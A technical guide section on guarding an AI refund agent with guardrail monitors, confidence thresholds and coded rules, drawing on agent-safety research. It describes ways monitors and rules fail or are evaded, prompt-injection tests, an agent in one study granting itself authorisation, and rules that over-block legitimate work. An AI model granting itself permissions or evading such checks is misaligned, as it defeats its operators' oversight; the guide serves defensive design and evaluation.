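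**Languages and customer groups.** An average can hide much worse results for some customers. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1.5% of requests from 90% of customers and 6.5% from the rest, the overall rate is 2%. *Exstill* compared six guardrails on prompts in five languages other than English. Five had detection scores between 83 and 88, and the sixth scored 56. The *HaloGuard 1.0* developers had to design their training data so that the model would not treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger.

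Dialect can have a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. Current guardrails may do better than those older classifiers, and the shop can check by comparing false-alarm rates across its customers' languages and writing styles.

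**Delay.** Pal and colleagues needed a verdict in less than a tenth of a second, which ruled out models they could reach only over an outside network. Their chosen model took 95 milliseconds at the median and approved 99 to 100% of legitimate requests. A smaller one took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67%. A third was better at rejecting bad requests but took 150 milliseconds, which was over the limit. The shop could use a fast model for messages and a slower, more accurate one just before payment, where a delay of a second or two does little harm.

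The amount of computing that checks need also varies widely. The first generation of Anthropic's weapons checks added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The second adds about 1%, because a check that uses very little computing screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

Before a guardrail blocks anything, the shop can run it for a silent period, in which it only logs its verdicts on live requests. Pal and colleagues used such a period to find legitimate requests that their list had left out. In a month, the shop's guardrail would flag about 434 requests, and staff could read them all for $1,736. Misses are harder to measure, because the 9,566 unflagged requests contain only 60 errors. Reading a random sample of 500 of them would cost $2,000 and find about three errors.

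A guardrail that looks good when it only logs its decisions may do damage once it starts to block. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two ways of deciding which permissions an agent needs for a task. A small trained classifier was stricter than a prompted Claude Haiku model, which made it the better choice for logging alone. In live use, however, it would have withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Haiku. Logging alone also won't show how customers react to blocking, so the shop should first turn on blocking for a small share of requests.

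### Arguments for and against guardrails

The main argument for guardrails is that they can take account of meaning that fixed rules can't express. *StepShield* (2026) compared a language model with a set of fixed text patterns for detecting agents that overstepped their instructions. The model caught 95.4% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of good ones. The patterns caught 86% of bad runs but wrongly flagged 78% of good ones. If 8.1% of runs were bad, about 60% of the model's alerts would be justified, compared with 9% of the patterns' alerts. These results are little evidence about precise rules such as a refund limit, which compares two numbers and doesn't interpret text.

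Guardrails may also do better than the people they replace. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and the researchers replaced one approval request per session with an obviously dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. Refund staff who spend six minutes on a flagged case should do much better than someone clicking through prompts.

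Guardrails make mistakes, and determined users can defeat them. Adding another guardrail sometimes helps. When Jing and colleagues placed Qwen3.5-27B after the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, it removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight valid ones. But when they placed gpt-oss-safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B, it removed the single wrong approval and rejected 171 more valid requests. The shop can use a simple rule in code for limits that must always hold, and keep guardrails for questions that require judgement.

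A more serious objection is that the guardrail may share the main model's blind spots. The shop's 300 errors are all cases that the agent got wrong, and a second model with the same information may well accept the same convincing photo. Better detection of danger won't necessarily solve this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's check had identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

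The shop can reduce the overlap by giving the guardrail different evidence, such as the customer's past claims, or a narrower question, such as whether the crack in the photo looks like damage from a fall. The shop can't tell from a public benchmark whether this works, so it has to run the guardrail on cases its own agent got wrong and count how many the guardrail catches.

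## Confidence thresholds: deciding when the system may act alone

If the agent's estimated chance of being right about the cracked kettle is 98% and the confidence threshold is 95%, the agent pays. If the estimate is 90%, the case goes to staff.

Statisticians call this selective prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe it with two measures in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to balance coverage against errors. An organisation can cap the error rate and automate as much as possible, or fix the share it wants to automate and minimise the errors.

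At a confidence threshold of 95%, the shop's workflow sends 800 of its 10,000 monthly requests to staff, and the agent would have decided 240 of those wrongly. The agent handles the other 9,200 alone and gets 60 wrong, a rate of 0.65%. The reviews cost $3,200 a month and the remaining errors $4,800, for a total of $8,000, compared with $24,000 without review, provided staff correct all 240 errors.

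### When a review is worth its cost

The 95% comes from a rule that goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong decision does and *C* the cost of a review. Acting alone costs *pH* on average, so the system should escalate when

*pH* > *C*

For the shop, 80*p* > 4 gives *p* > 0.05, so the agent needs to be at least 95% likely to be right.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share *e* of cases wrong, a review really costs *C* + *eH*, and the rule becomes

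*p* > *C*/*H* + *e*

If the error rate is 2%, the cut-off rises to 0.07 and the threshold drops to 93%. The agent should then handle more cases alone, because a review removes less of the risk.

The rule applies to each case separately, so a high average error rate among reviewed cases doesn't show that every review is worthwhile. In the example, 30% of the 800 reviewed decisions were wrong. But if the 200 with the highest confidence estimates contained only four errors, reviewing them would cost $800 and save $320. The agent's estimates would be too low in that range, and the shop should lower the threshold.

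Costs also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a different review cost for each case, and the shop can vary the cost of a wrong decision in the same way. If a wrong decision on a small claim costs $20, the agent should escalate when its chance of error exceeds 20%. If a wrong decision on a large claim costs $190, the cut-off is about 2%.

Staff may also lack time to review every case the rule selects. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore adds a limit on the share of cases people can review. By its criteria, a system does not qualify to work alone if no threshold meets both that limit and the error target.

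Chow's rule assumes that *p* is known, but estimates of *p* for language models are often far off. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates have large errors.

### Ordering cases and stating probabilities

A score can fail in two ways. It can give the wrong probabilities, or it can fail to separate right decisions from wrong ones.

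A score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 95% of the decisions scored at 95% turn out to be right. Testers usually sort the scores into bands and compute the expected calibration error:

*E* = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of the *n* cases that fall in band *m*, *c*ₘ is their average confidence and *a*ₘ is the share that were right. An error of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

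The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. An agent that reports 97% confidence for every refund is perfectly calibrated on the shop's traffic, but its AUROC is 0.5, and at a threshold of 95% it never escalates a case to staff. An agent that reports 99.9% whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong also escalates nothing at that threshold, but the shop can fix this by raising the threshold to 99.5%.

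On a set of very hard exam questions, the agent's own stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.656. The method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) cut the error to 0.031 but raised the AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644.

The next table shows how much ranking helps the shop when staff review the 800 lowest-scoring requests. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width.

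| AUROC | Errors among the 800 | Reviews and remaining errors, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24 | $25,300 |
| 0.65 | 57 | $22,700 |
| 0.75 | 92 | $19,800 |
| 0.85 | 146 | $15,500 |
| 0.96 | 240 | $8,000 |

Without a threshold, the errors cost $24,000, so a score of 0.65 barely pays for itself. The shop's example requires a score of 0.96, which is better than any measured below.

### Where the score comes from

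**Token probabilities** require the least extra computation of any source, because the model already calculates them. They work best when the output is a single label, such as "approve" or "refuse". In longer text, the probability is spread over many wordings of the same answer.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) tested two models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It averaged token probabilities and the models' stated confidence over each conversation and checked how well each average predicted failure. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66, and stated confidence 0.52 to 0.69. On the retail tasks, which most resemble refunds, neither exceeded 0.60. The paper also notes that most leading models don't consistently give users access to token probabilities.

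**Stated confidence** is available from any model, since it only requires asking for a percentage. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
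|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating made the estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the original estimates to fit the outcomes worked better, cutting the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't help anyone choose which code to review. The bug-hunting prompt seemed to improve the order for the other two models, but with only 100 tasks, this could be chance.

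These models are from late 2025. Current ones may do better, but the shop shouldn't assume so. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. Two models scored better than the human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

**Agreement across repeated answers** is how often a model reaches the same result when run several times. It can't expose an error that the model makes every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the error rate at that level of agreement was 28%. GPT-4.1 is an older model, but Ding found similar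 overconfidence in a small check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7.

Agreement can still be more useful than signals that take less computation. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Token probability was the best-calibrated signal in 13 of 16 comparisons when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but agreement was best in 13 of 16 when they reasoned first. A likely reason is that once a model has written out reasoning for an answer, it gives that answer a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. However, checking agreement across five runs of a refund agent requires five sets of tool calls, with payments blocked in all of them.

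**A separate predictor** learns from past runs whose outcomes are known. Zhang, Xiong and Wu compute 48 features from the token probabilities in a run, such as how confidence changes between steps, and fit a simple formula that uses them to estimate the chance of success. On a set of factual questions, the formula's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead estimates confidence by retrieving similar past tasks and their outcomes. The method's AUROC averaged 0.86 on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. The estimates improved as the collection of past tasks grew. This approach suits the shop, which can record how staff judged earlier refunds. A collection of unchecked decisions would be much less useful, because it would count every undetected error as a success.

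### Early mistakes and later confidence

A refund agent makes several decisions in a row, and confidence in each one isn't enough to determine confidence in the result. If five steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 95%, but only if the steps are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two steps that depend on the same coin flip, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if both need heads and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

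An early mistake can also make later steps look certain. If a customer has bought two kettles and the agent looks up the wrong order, it will still find a kettle, a price and a recent delivery date. The later steps are all consistent with that order, so the agent has no obvious reason to doubt the payment.

Lin and colleagues measured this with two small open models on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. They used a planning program to check whether each step took the agent further from its goal. At the first wrong step, both models stated an average confidence of about 85% in the action. Only 10% of those runs succeeded for one model and 8% for the other.

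The models' forecasts for the whole task also became too optimistic as the runs went on. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, drifted the same way on short research questions, from 25 points too high to 61 points too high, though the later figure is based on 13 measurements.

Step counts predicted success on the household tasks better than Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53, because failing runs tended to continue until the limit. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts scored 0.29, which means its higher forecasts tended to go with failure. Rescaling those forecasts reduced the calibration error to zero, but only by giving every step effectively the same 11% chance of success. The shop should be careful with step counts, since a refund conversation may be long just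 because the customer is talkative. *Confidence Comes from Experience* leaves step counts out because they can predict failure for spurious reasons.

Falling confidence does not reliably predict failure either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates partway through the coding tasks, confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. It fell by similar amounts whether the run later succeeded or failed.

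Training on final outcomes seems to help a model predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for step-by-step estimates that matched how the whole run ended. With recorded runs from three simulated environments, this raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to customer service, but the shop can likewise train its predictor on whether the refund was right. It should compute the score just before payment, when the complete run is available.

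### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

Because stated probabilities are so unreliable, the shop should set its threshold by testing it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a procedure that comes with a guarantee:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among automatic decisions, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. The shop might choose 1% and 10%.
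2. Draw recent requests at random, run the agent on them and have staff label each decision right or wrong. These are the calibration cases.
3. Start with a high threshold. Count the calibration cases above it (*n*) and the errors among them (*k*).
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate *R* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases is exactly δ.
5. Lower the threshold in small steps, and keep the last one before the bound exceeds α.

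Testing the thresholds in a fixed order keeps the shop from choosing one that looked good only by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* instead applies a stricter standard to each threshold tested.

With 500 labelled requests, about 460 would be above the shop's 95% threshold, including three errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1.4%, so the threshold fails even though the true rate is 0.65%. With 2,000 labelled requests, the shop would expect 12 errors in 1,840, and the threshold passes with a bound of 0.96%. Those labels cost $8,000. The shop also has to start at a threshold with at least 230 cases above it, because with fewer cases the bound can't fall below 1% even if there are no errors.

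*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a simpler calculation with a weaker guarantee. It controls the average of a loss that can never increase as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among automatic decisions doesn't qualify, since a higher threshold may remove more right decisions than wrong ones. The share of all requests that the agent handles alone and gets wrong does qualify. If *k* of the *n* labelled requests fall into that group, the shop picks the lowest threshold at which

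(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 2,000 labelled requests and a target of 0.7%, or 70 requests a month, *k* can be at most 13. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the shop might have drawn, so with an unlucky sample the true rate could exceed the target. Jung and colleagues' procedure limits the chance of that to δ.

Both guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration cases. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to software controllers, states this condition as exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the calibration and future cases does not depend on their order.

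Practical mistakes can also break the guarantee. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) measured three of them on systems that read data from documents:

- **Related cases.** Errors cluster within documents, which roughly halved the effective sample size. Several requests from one customer could have the same effect at the shop.
- **Reused data.** When researchers fitted the score on the same cases they used to set the threshold, the error rate was 12.7% against a target of 10%, and 95% of the trials missed the target.
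- **Tied scores.** If most cases have the same score, no threshold can separate them. Models that state 95% for almost everything create this problem.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* forbids anyone to relax the threshold after seeing the errors in the final test on held-out cases.

### The Trust or Escalate experiment

Jung and colleagues tested their procedure on language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A small model, Mistral-7B, judged each pair first. If its confidence was below its threshold, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence was also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was too low as well, the system gave no verdict.

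To estimate confidence, they prompted each model five times, each time with example judgements from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, using this average instead of GPT-4's plain token probability cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

They then set thresholds on 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement with people:

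| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold simply set at 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just meets the target on the labelled pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, guaranteed procedure | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The procedure met the target in at least 90% of runs, as guaranteed. The third row shows why the upper bound is necessary. A threshold that just meets the target on the labelled pairs leaves no margin for sampling error, so it misses the target on new pairs about half the time. Using the bound reduced coverage by only two points in this comparison, though the guaranteed procedure also benefited from two extra models.

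To achieve this, the system left 44% of pairs without a verdict. Its target was also much looser than the shop's. Getting one automatic decision in ten wrong might be tolerable when comparing summaries, but it would triple the shop's current error rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the statistical method than for automating refunds.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

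Jung and colleagues also set thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The procedure still met its target in more than 90% of runs. But this was a mild change, because the kind of question and the judging task stayed the same, and the shop could face harder ones.

A new kind of request may get a high confidence score because it resembles familiar ones. If requests about other sellers' goods grow to 5% of the total and the agent confidently gets them all wrong, the error rate among automatic decisions rises from 0.65% to about 6%, despite the guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that change over time, but no calculation can supply labels for a kind of case nobody has seen.

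Confidence scores also tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to state better-calibrated confidence and averaged it over answers that agreed. After training, the calibration error was 9.7 points on the kinds of question used in training and 18.2 on other kinds. The error on those other kinds was also larger before training, so some of the gap may exist because those questions are harder.

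A random sample of 200 automatic decisions would contain about 11 of the wrong ones on other sellers' goods and cost $800 to review.

A policy change makes old labels wrong. If the shop cut its claim period from 30 days to 14 last week, the calibration cases still count a refund on day 20 as correct. A workflow that retrieves the old policy will keep approving such claims with the same confidence. Staff can relabel the affected cases. Until the shop retests the threshold, claims made between day 15 and day 30 should go to a person whatever their score.

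A model update can shift every score. If a new version's scores are three points higher, a decision that used to score 93% now scores 96% and skips review. If the cases keep the same order, raising the threshold solves the problem, but an update can also make the ranking worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on models' consistency, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a common way to improve models, can worsen calibration.

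The shop should rerun its labelled requests through the new version and choose the threshold again. It can also monitor the share of requests below the threshold without needing labels. A drop from 8% to 3% on similar traffic would be a clear reason to stop and check.

### Which work suits a threshold

Thresholds work best on large numbers of similar cases with answers that somebody can check, such as fields read from invoices. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, combines two readings of the same document with measures of image quality and layout. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.928 on a public set of invoices, and fields in the top confidence band were right 99.1% of the time, compared with about 73% overall. Kumar works for Perfios, a software company, so a buyer should repeat the test on its own documents. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) adds a guaranteed threshold to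 this kind of system and sends the remaining fields to people.

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims that filters out extractions with confidence below 0.7. A default threshold like this means little until somebody has checked how often extractions just above it are right. The paper recommends regular audits against experts' work.

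The refund workflow has several tasks of this kind, such as reading the price from a photographed receipt or sorting messages into damage, late delivery and wrong item. A threshold works less well for deciding whether a customer's story is true, because staff may never learn the right answer and a dishonest customer can raise the agent's confidence by sending a better photo.

Confidence thresholds are a poor fit for long coding tasks for now, because agents predicted their own success badly in the tests above. They are also a poor fit for work with few cases. A firm that reviews 50 contracts a month would need more than three years to collect 2,000 labels, and its contracts and models would have changed by then.

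Thresholds also fail for rare, very costly mistakes. If wrongly deleting customer records, for example, would cost $50,000, a $4 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.008%. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 37,500 error-free cases to show that errors above a threshold were that rare. It is cheaper to require approval for every such action, or to deny the system permission to take it.

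## Deterministic constraints: rules enforced by code

When a single wrong action could do serious harm, developers can block it in ordinary code without estimating how likely the agent is to attempt it. Code can limit the form of the model's output, the tools and records the agent can reach, the values it sends, and the order of its actions.

### Limits on form

The payment tool needs an order number, an item and an amount, and it can't use an amount written as "about sixty dollars". A schema formally describes the output a program will accept. It might require the amount to be a number with two decimal places and the action to be "pay", "refuse" or "hand over".

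Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before each token, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so softmax gives them zero probability and divides all the probability among the allowed tokens in the same proportions as before.

In Hydari and Iqbal's toy refund agent, a lookup has a probability of 64% and an escalation 20%. If the schema allows only those two actions at that step, their probabilities become 76% and 24%. The agent can then no longer deny a request without looking anything up.

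Output that matches the schema can still contain a wrong value. If the schema requires an order number and the customer hasn't given one, the model has to make one up, so the schema should allow "unknown". The output may also be cut off at a length limit, so the payment tool still has to check what it receives.

### Limits on permission and values

The refund agent needs to read orders and request refunds, but not to change prices or delete records, so the shop can give it read-only access to the order database. Ordinary code can also add the customer's ID from the login system to every lookup. The database then returns only that customer's orders, whatever order number the model writes.

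Value limits check a call against the shop's records. For example, a refund can't exceed the price paid, and one of $200 or more needs a member of staff. Some limits, such as the rule against refunding an item twice, depend on earlier events.

Rules that check each call in isolation can miss attacks and also block legitimate work. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations and handles casualty records. Such rules missed six of nine attacks and blocked three of nine legitimate missions. Checks that also used the earlier steps, the locations and the text of documents stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate mission. The researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the checks would handle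 other attacks.

### Limits on order

A state machine is a list of the stages a case can be in and the permitted moves between them. For a refund, the stages might be:

new request → customer identified → order found → claim decided → refund paid

A case can move to "handed to staff" from any stage before payment, and the payment tool works only at the "claim decided" stage. Code moves the case to "customer identified" when the login system confirms who the customer is, so a customer can't reach that stage by persuading the model that she has already proved her identity.

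A workflow graph adds model instructions and tools to each stage. *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that runs a shopping assistant at Kakao, a Korean internet company. Each step that calls the model has its own instructions, and each tool has an input schema and an output schema. The software uses constrained decoding when the model's output goes to a tool. The step that writes the purchase message receives only the purchase details, so the model can't mix in a product from earlier in the conversation.

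### One payment rule and three calls

The shop could combine several of these limits in one rule:

```
Before pay_refund(item, amount), in one database transaction:

  if the login system has not confirmed the customer   -> refuse
  if the order record is missing or unreadable         -> escalate
  if the order belongs to another customer             -> refuse
  if the item has a refund paid or pending             -> refuse
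  if amount <= 0 or amount > price paid for the item   -> refuse
  if amount + other refunds in this case >= $200       -> escalate

  otherwise mark the refund as pending, then pay
```

In the permitted case, a logged-in customer asks for a $60 refund on the kettle, which cost $60 and has no earlier refund. The call passes all six conditions, so the code marks the refund as pending and pays it.

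The refund payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent calls the tool again. The code finds the pending refund, rejects the second call and returns the reason, so the agent can tell the customer that the refund is already being processed.

The agent has already paid a customer $150 for a coffee machine when the customer claims for a $70 item from the same delivery. The rule checks the combined total of $220, so it escalates the second payment to staff. A rule that checked only the $70 would have allowed it.

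The transaction matters when two calls arrive at almost the same moment. Without it, both could find no earlier refund, and both would pay.

### What the rule guarantees

If every refund passes through this code, the rule is correct and the records it reads are accurate, then no customer receives more than the price paid, no item is refunded twice, and no case reaches $200 without staff involvement. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a new model version or a hostile customer can't weaken it.

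The guarantee covers only what must not happen. An agent that refuses every valid claim also satisfies it.

### A second route to the same money

The agent may have other ways to give a customer $60. It could issue store credit, or cancel the order and trigger an automatic refund. A rule that applies only to the payment tool doesn't cover either of these.

Kekatos and colleagues found this fault in their own system. Three tools could put a casualty record in a forbidden location without triggering the location check. They discovered each gap by a different accident, one of them when the agent hit it during a live run. They then wrote a test that tries a forbidden placement with every tool that can place a record. The shop needs a similar test for every tool that can move money or credit. It should also put the rule inside the payment system, which most of these routes pass through.

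### An incomplete or mistaken rule

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the written airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, into coded rules. On the retail tasks, the rules still let through 40 changes that broke the policy. Of these, 21 fell under two clauses for which the system had produced no rule, including one on where a refund may go.

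A coded rule can also block actions that the policy allows. The airline policy says that customers can't modify basic economy flights, but another clause lets them change cabin. The coded rule blocked both kinds of change. In a sample the researchers reviewed, the rule blocked 15 attempts, all to change only the cabin, and they count at least four of these refusals as wrong. Their hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the coded rules with them could not reveal it.

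The shop's rule is also ambiguous. If a customer uses a $10 voucher towards a $60 kettle, "price paid" could mean $60 or $50, and someone has to decide which before a programmer writes the comparison.

### False data

If the model supplies the price paid as an input to the payment tool, it can misread a receipt as $90 and refund $90 for the $60 kettle, and the comparison of refund to price will still pass. The code should instead read the price from the order record. The check can still fail if the record is wrong, for example if it shows $84 for the kettle.

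The agent must also be unable to create the facts that the rule relies on. In Kekatos and colleagues' system, releasing a casualty record required an authorisation, but the agent had access to the tool that granted authorisations and used it to authorise itself. After the repair, the software recorded who had granted each authorisation and ignored any that the agent had granted.

Yu and colleagues' rules use facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims, but those sources can also be misleading. For example, one of their banking rules allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker could become an approved recipient by sending the account a small payment. The researchers describe this weakness but did not test it, because the attacks in their benchmark can't create transactions.

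### A wrong refund that every rule permits

A customer writes that the kettle's lid cracked the third time she boiled it. The agent misreads the refund policy as covering any damage reported within 30 days, including damage from use, and calls the payment tool for $60. The call meets all six conditions, so the code issues the refund.

Coded rules do nothing to prevent the shop's 300 wrong decisions a month, because code can check that the model gave a permitted answer but not that the answer is true. For example, the shop might add a required field for the cause of damage and block payment unless the field contains "transit". But the model fills in that field, and if it has misread the policy, it will write "transit".

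### From written policies to coded rules

A policy language lets people write such rules in a short standard form, separate from the agent's code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to enforce. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the action is to ask the user. Other actions stop the agent, make it do something else or have the model re-examine its plan.

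The researchers tested rules for a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazard, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the hazard. With them, it carried out none. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards, so the result shows that rules can stop dangers their authors know about. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules, 96% of the cases they flagged were dangerous, but they missed 29% of the dangerous cases.

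Yu and colleagues used a model only to propose rules. Their software ran the model five times on each policy, rejected or repaired faulty proposals, and kept the rules that most runs agreed on. One proposed rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past it. Such structural faults affected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. In a separate trial without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

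The finished rules greatly reduced violations by an agent running on a fairly small open model:

| Result | Airline, no rules | Airline, rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Same, if one "yes" from the customer covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed, average run | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

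The second row matters because much of the apparent improvement depends on how strictly one reads the policy's requirement for confirmation. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the rules in place, though it completed at least as many tasks. The differences in the last row could be due to chance, but the probability of succeeding three times out of three on the airline tasks rose from 23% to 37%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Yu, Kim and Choi work for Corners, a company that has not released the software, so outsiders can check the printed rules but can't rerun the system.

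### What the rules cost

Some tasks go unfinished under enforcement because they can't be completed within the rules. Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated missions with a simple planning program that did not account for the rules. Without enforcement, the program broke the rules in 77% of missions and delivered the casualty record in every mission. With enforcement, it never broke the rules, but it delivered the record in only 85% of missions. In all the missions it abandoned, no permitted destination was reachable.

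Rules also cause losses when they block legitimate work. Wang and colleagues' robot completed 58.6% of safe tasks without rules and 54.3% with them. Yu and colleagues measured a much wider range of losses on AgentDojo, a public test in which documents the agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. Their rules mostly blocked payments, messages and other actions aimed at a target the user had not named.

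| Kind of work, with no attack under way | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Chance could explain the travel and banking losses, but it could not plausibly explain the other two. In the chat tasks, users often want the agent to open a link or message a channel that it finds while reading. Attackers want the same kind of action, so the rules can't distinguish an attacker's request from a user's. But the rules also cut the success rate of attacks on the banking agent from 46.5% to zero. Refunds should be closer to banking than to chat, because the money normally goes back to the card used to pay.

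A rule can also hold up a customer because of a technical error. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline conversations, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, but the rule required a new confirmation for each attempt. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a person, although it could have asked the customer to confirm again. Yu and colleagues defend the rule because a retry may differ from what the customer approved.

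If more than one in 20 of the claims a rule blocks are valid, refusing them costs the shop more than sending them to staff, so the rule should send them to staff. The break-even point is the same as for guardrail flags.

### Testing the rules before launch

**Boundary tests.** Because the rules are deterministic, each test needs to run only once. The shop can reuse the three claims around the $200 limit from its simulation set. If a programmer types ">" where the rule needs "≥", only the $200.00 test will fail. For the kettle, $60.00 should pass and $60.01 should not, and the tests should include zero and a negative amount. Each condition also needs a test case that violates it but meets all the other conditions, so that deleting any line of the rule makes some test fail.

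Hand-written tests tend to reflect their author's assumptions. When Kekatos and colleagues generated hundreds of random variations on their missions, their system refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind because two parts of the code looked up the same authorisation under different names. The hand-written attacks of that kind could not expose the mismatch because none of them included an authorisation.

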